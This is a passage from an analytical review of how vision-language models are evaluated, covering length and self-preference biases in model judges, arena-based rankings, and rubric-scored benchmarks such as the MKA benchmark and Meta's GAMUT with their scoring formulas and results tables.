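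When Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4V as a judge, it agreed with voters 78% of the time on contests with a clear winner, but only 57% of the time when ties and "both bad" votes were included. A ranking based on imperfect judgements can still be accurate because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, although a consistent bias does not.

The WildVision results may show such a bias. Voters rated Gemini Pro Vision slightly above Claude 3 Sonnet, at 1,061 to 1,044, which implies it should win about 52% of their contests. Under the automatic judge, it won only 32.6%. Its answers averaged 66 tokens, compared with 120 for Claude 3 Sonnet. CogVLM, whose answers were similarly short, also did much worse with the judge than its arena rating implied. The judge may favour long answers more than people do, although the 500 questions may also have suited these models less well than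 the arena's questions did.

In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), Zeng, Luo and colleagues found a related bias in a newer judge, GPT-4.1. When it scored models' critiques of answers to visual tasks, it tended to favor longer, more elaborate ones. Models also had particular trouble choosing between a middling answer and a good one. That could matter in a leaderboard, where the most interesting comparisons are often between models of similar quality.

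An automatic test also reflects the tastes of the users whose questions and votes it imitates. Chou and colleagues compared VisionArena-Bench and WildVision-Bench with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for 16 models. VisionArena-Bench correlated with the leaderboard at 0.97 and WildVision-Bench at only 0.80, even though WildVision-Bench had correlated with its own arena at 0.94. The two figures for WildVision-Bench come from different sets of models, but a test built from one site's questions may predict preferences on another site less well.

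MM-AlignBench applies the same method to 252 open-ended questions that people wrote or checked. GPT-4o again compares each model's answers with Claude 3 Sonnet's. The benchmark accompanies *OmniAlign-V*, a set of about 200,000 training examples with deliberately long, knowledge-rich answers. Judges and voters both tend to favour longer answers, so a higher score after training on long answers doesn't by itself show that a model's answers have become more useful. Comparing answers of equal length would be more convincing.

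A single preference also doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer. *FLASK* (2023) addresses this for text-only models by scoring each answer on the skills the question requires. One of these is how well the answer fits the user's intentions and expectations. MultiSkill brought this skill-by-skill grading of alignment to vision-language models. A developer could use it to see whether users dislike a model's answers because they are inaccurate or because they miss the point of the question, as long as the judge can tell these faults apart.

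### Grading professional work against expert criteria

Some benchmarks grade answers with rubrics instead of asking which answer is better. The rubrics in *KOFFVQA* covered questions about single images, but newer ones cover much larger tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind designed, with 200 private tasks from ten industries. The models work from files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and produce reports, spreadsheets, slide decks or marked-up images. They can run code, search the web and inspect the images for up to 250 steps.

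Experts wrote the rubrics, which average about 70 weighted criteria per task. "Regression" criteria are basic requirements that models should already meet, and "Climb" criteria are harder ones meant to separate strong models. The main score uses only the Climb criteria:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion i, and $m_i$ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if it doesn't. If a task had three such criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, work that met the first and last would score 70%. GPT-6 Luna does the grading.

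Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score when the benchmark launched in November 2026, at 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 53%. The score leaves out the basic criteria. If models pass most of these, as intended, Fable 5.2's work met more than 57% of the whole rubric. The score is also not the share of reports that were good enough to use, since an engineer might reject a report that met nearly every criterion if the model had misread one critical dimension on a drawing.

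The Regression criteria can also reveal when a new model starts to fail at something easy, without making the main score easier to saturate.

The results also vary by industry. Claude Fable 5.2 led in five of the ten industries, one of them jointly, while Gemini 4 Carbon led in healthcare and Gemini 4 Argon in science. Each industry had only 20 tasks on average, so some of these leads may be due to chance. Cost can matter more than a small difference in quality. Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $31.97 per task, compared with $6.29 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $1.11 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored within ten points of the leader.

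Private tasks are harder for developers to train on, but outsiders cannot check whether the criteria are sensible. The announcement gives no figures for how often GPT-6 Luna's grades match those of experts, a significant omission for a test that relies on one model to make thousands of decisions.

### Grading whether an answer is complete

Meta's GAMUT benchmark mainly tests whether an answer includes everything it should. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,813 questions about images, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question shows a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it.

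A simple list of required facts works badly for many such questions. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer might name any two of seven. GAMUT handles this by first describing the structure of a good answer and then converting that description into separate checks by fixed rules:

- A single fact becomes one check.
- A list in which every item is required, such as the main ingredients of a dish, becomes one check per item.
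- A list of acceptable options becomes a check for a minimum number, such as two of the seven dishes, with extra credit for naming more.
- A process becomes a check for each step and another for the order of the required steps.
- A relationship, such as a contrast between two products, becomes a check that the answer identifies the related thing and one for each aspect of the connection.

Each check is critical, valuable or background, and a question has about 15 checks on average. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, omits the content or contradicts it. For each level of importance, the score is

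$$s = \frac{M+0.5P-2C}{M+P+S+2C}$$

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks that are met, partly met, missing and contradicted. The final score gives the critical level a weight of 60%, the valuable level 30% and the background level 10%.

Suppose an answer meets four of six critical checks, partly meets one and omits one. Its score for that level is 4.5/6, or 75%. If it gets the last point wrong instead of omitting it, the score falls to 2.5/7, or 36%. The penalty discourages guessing. A model that has met three of six checks and omitted the others raises its expected score by attempting one more only if it has at least a 68% chance of being right.

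The table shows the percentage of checks with each result for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.4 | 12.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 | 33.0 |

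GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B met almost the same share of checks, but Qwen3-VL contradicted nearly twice as many and scored almost ten points lower. For every model, omissions were far more common than contradictions, so a benchmark that checked only whether the stated facts were true would miss most of the failures.

The scoring still favours long answers to some extent. A false statement lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the checks, and naming a dish outside the list of seven has no effect. A model could therefore add many doubtful claims on points that the rubric doesn't cover without losing marks. Combining GAMUT with a test of whether each statement is true would fix this.

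Chen and colleagues also rewrote the questions to name the object in the picture and ran them without images. Every model did better, with gains ranging from 6.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22.3 for GPT-4o. The researchers call the gain roughly constant and conclude that models differ mainly in knowledge, not vision. But GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o fell from 8.4 points with images to 2.0 without them, so most of that lead came from working with the picture. Still, even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 73.7% when told what the object was, so much of what its answers lacked had nothing to do with recognising the picture.

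*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of evaluation to full reports with citations, using 140 tasks that experts wrote across 21 fields. Chen and colleagues object that its model judge rates a report's overall quality, which they consider less reliable than narrow checks.

### Shared faults and the choice of criteria

Narrow checks limit a judge's discretion but don't remove its biases. Chen and colleagues had three models grade all the GAMUT answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 produced identical rankings, and their scores differed by at most 1.8 points. The third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave every model higher scores. The scores don't support the paper's statement that no judge favours its own answers.

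| Model graded | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Qwen3-VL 235B as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 38.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.1 | 18.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 9.3 |

Qwen3-VL 235B raised its own score the most among the 14 models, and it raised its smaller relative's score more than twice as much as that of Llama 4 Scout, which had a similar score from Gemini. These increases moved both Qwen models up the ranking. The judge may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. If it tends to miss contradictions in any model's answers, that could also help the Qwen models, which made the most. But Llama 4 Scout contradicted almost as many checks as Qwen3-VL 235B and gained much less.

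As with *KOFFVQA*, agreement between graders who use the same rubrics can't show that the criteria are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the GAMUT questions, researched the answers, drafted the rubrics and then ranked first. People reviewed and revised the drafts, and the claims cite web pages, so its lead may be deserved. But a model that drafts a rubric is likely to include the same facts in its own answers. Drafting some rubrics with another company's model and comparing the rankings would test whether this helped Gemini.

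The weights also reflect a judgment about what users need. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points on GAMUT because it made fewer false statements. If contradictions were penalized no more than omissions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would get credit for about 58% of all checks and Claude Opus 4.8 for 52%, before weighting by importance. A person asking about a wild mushroom would probably want false statements penalized heavily, while someone looking for dinner ideas might prefer the fuller answer.

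A published rubric at least makes such choices visible, so a developer can change the weights and recalculate the scores. Votes don't show why people preferred an answer unless the site asks, but they can reflect needs that the experts didn't anticipate. GAMUT's questions were chosen to call for answers of several paragraphs, while someone wearing smart glasses in a shop may want only two sentences. A two-sentence answer would fail most of the 15 checks, even if the person who asked preferred it.
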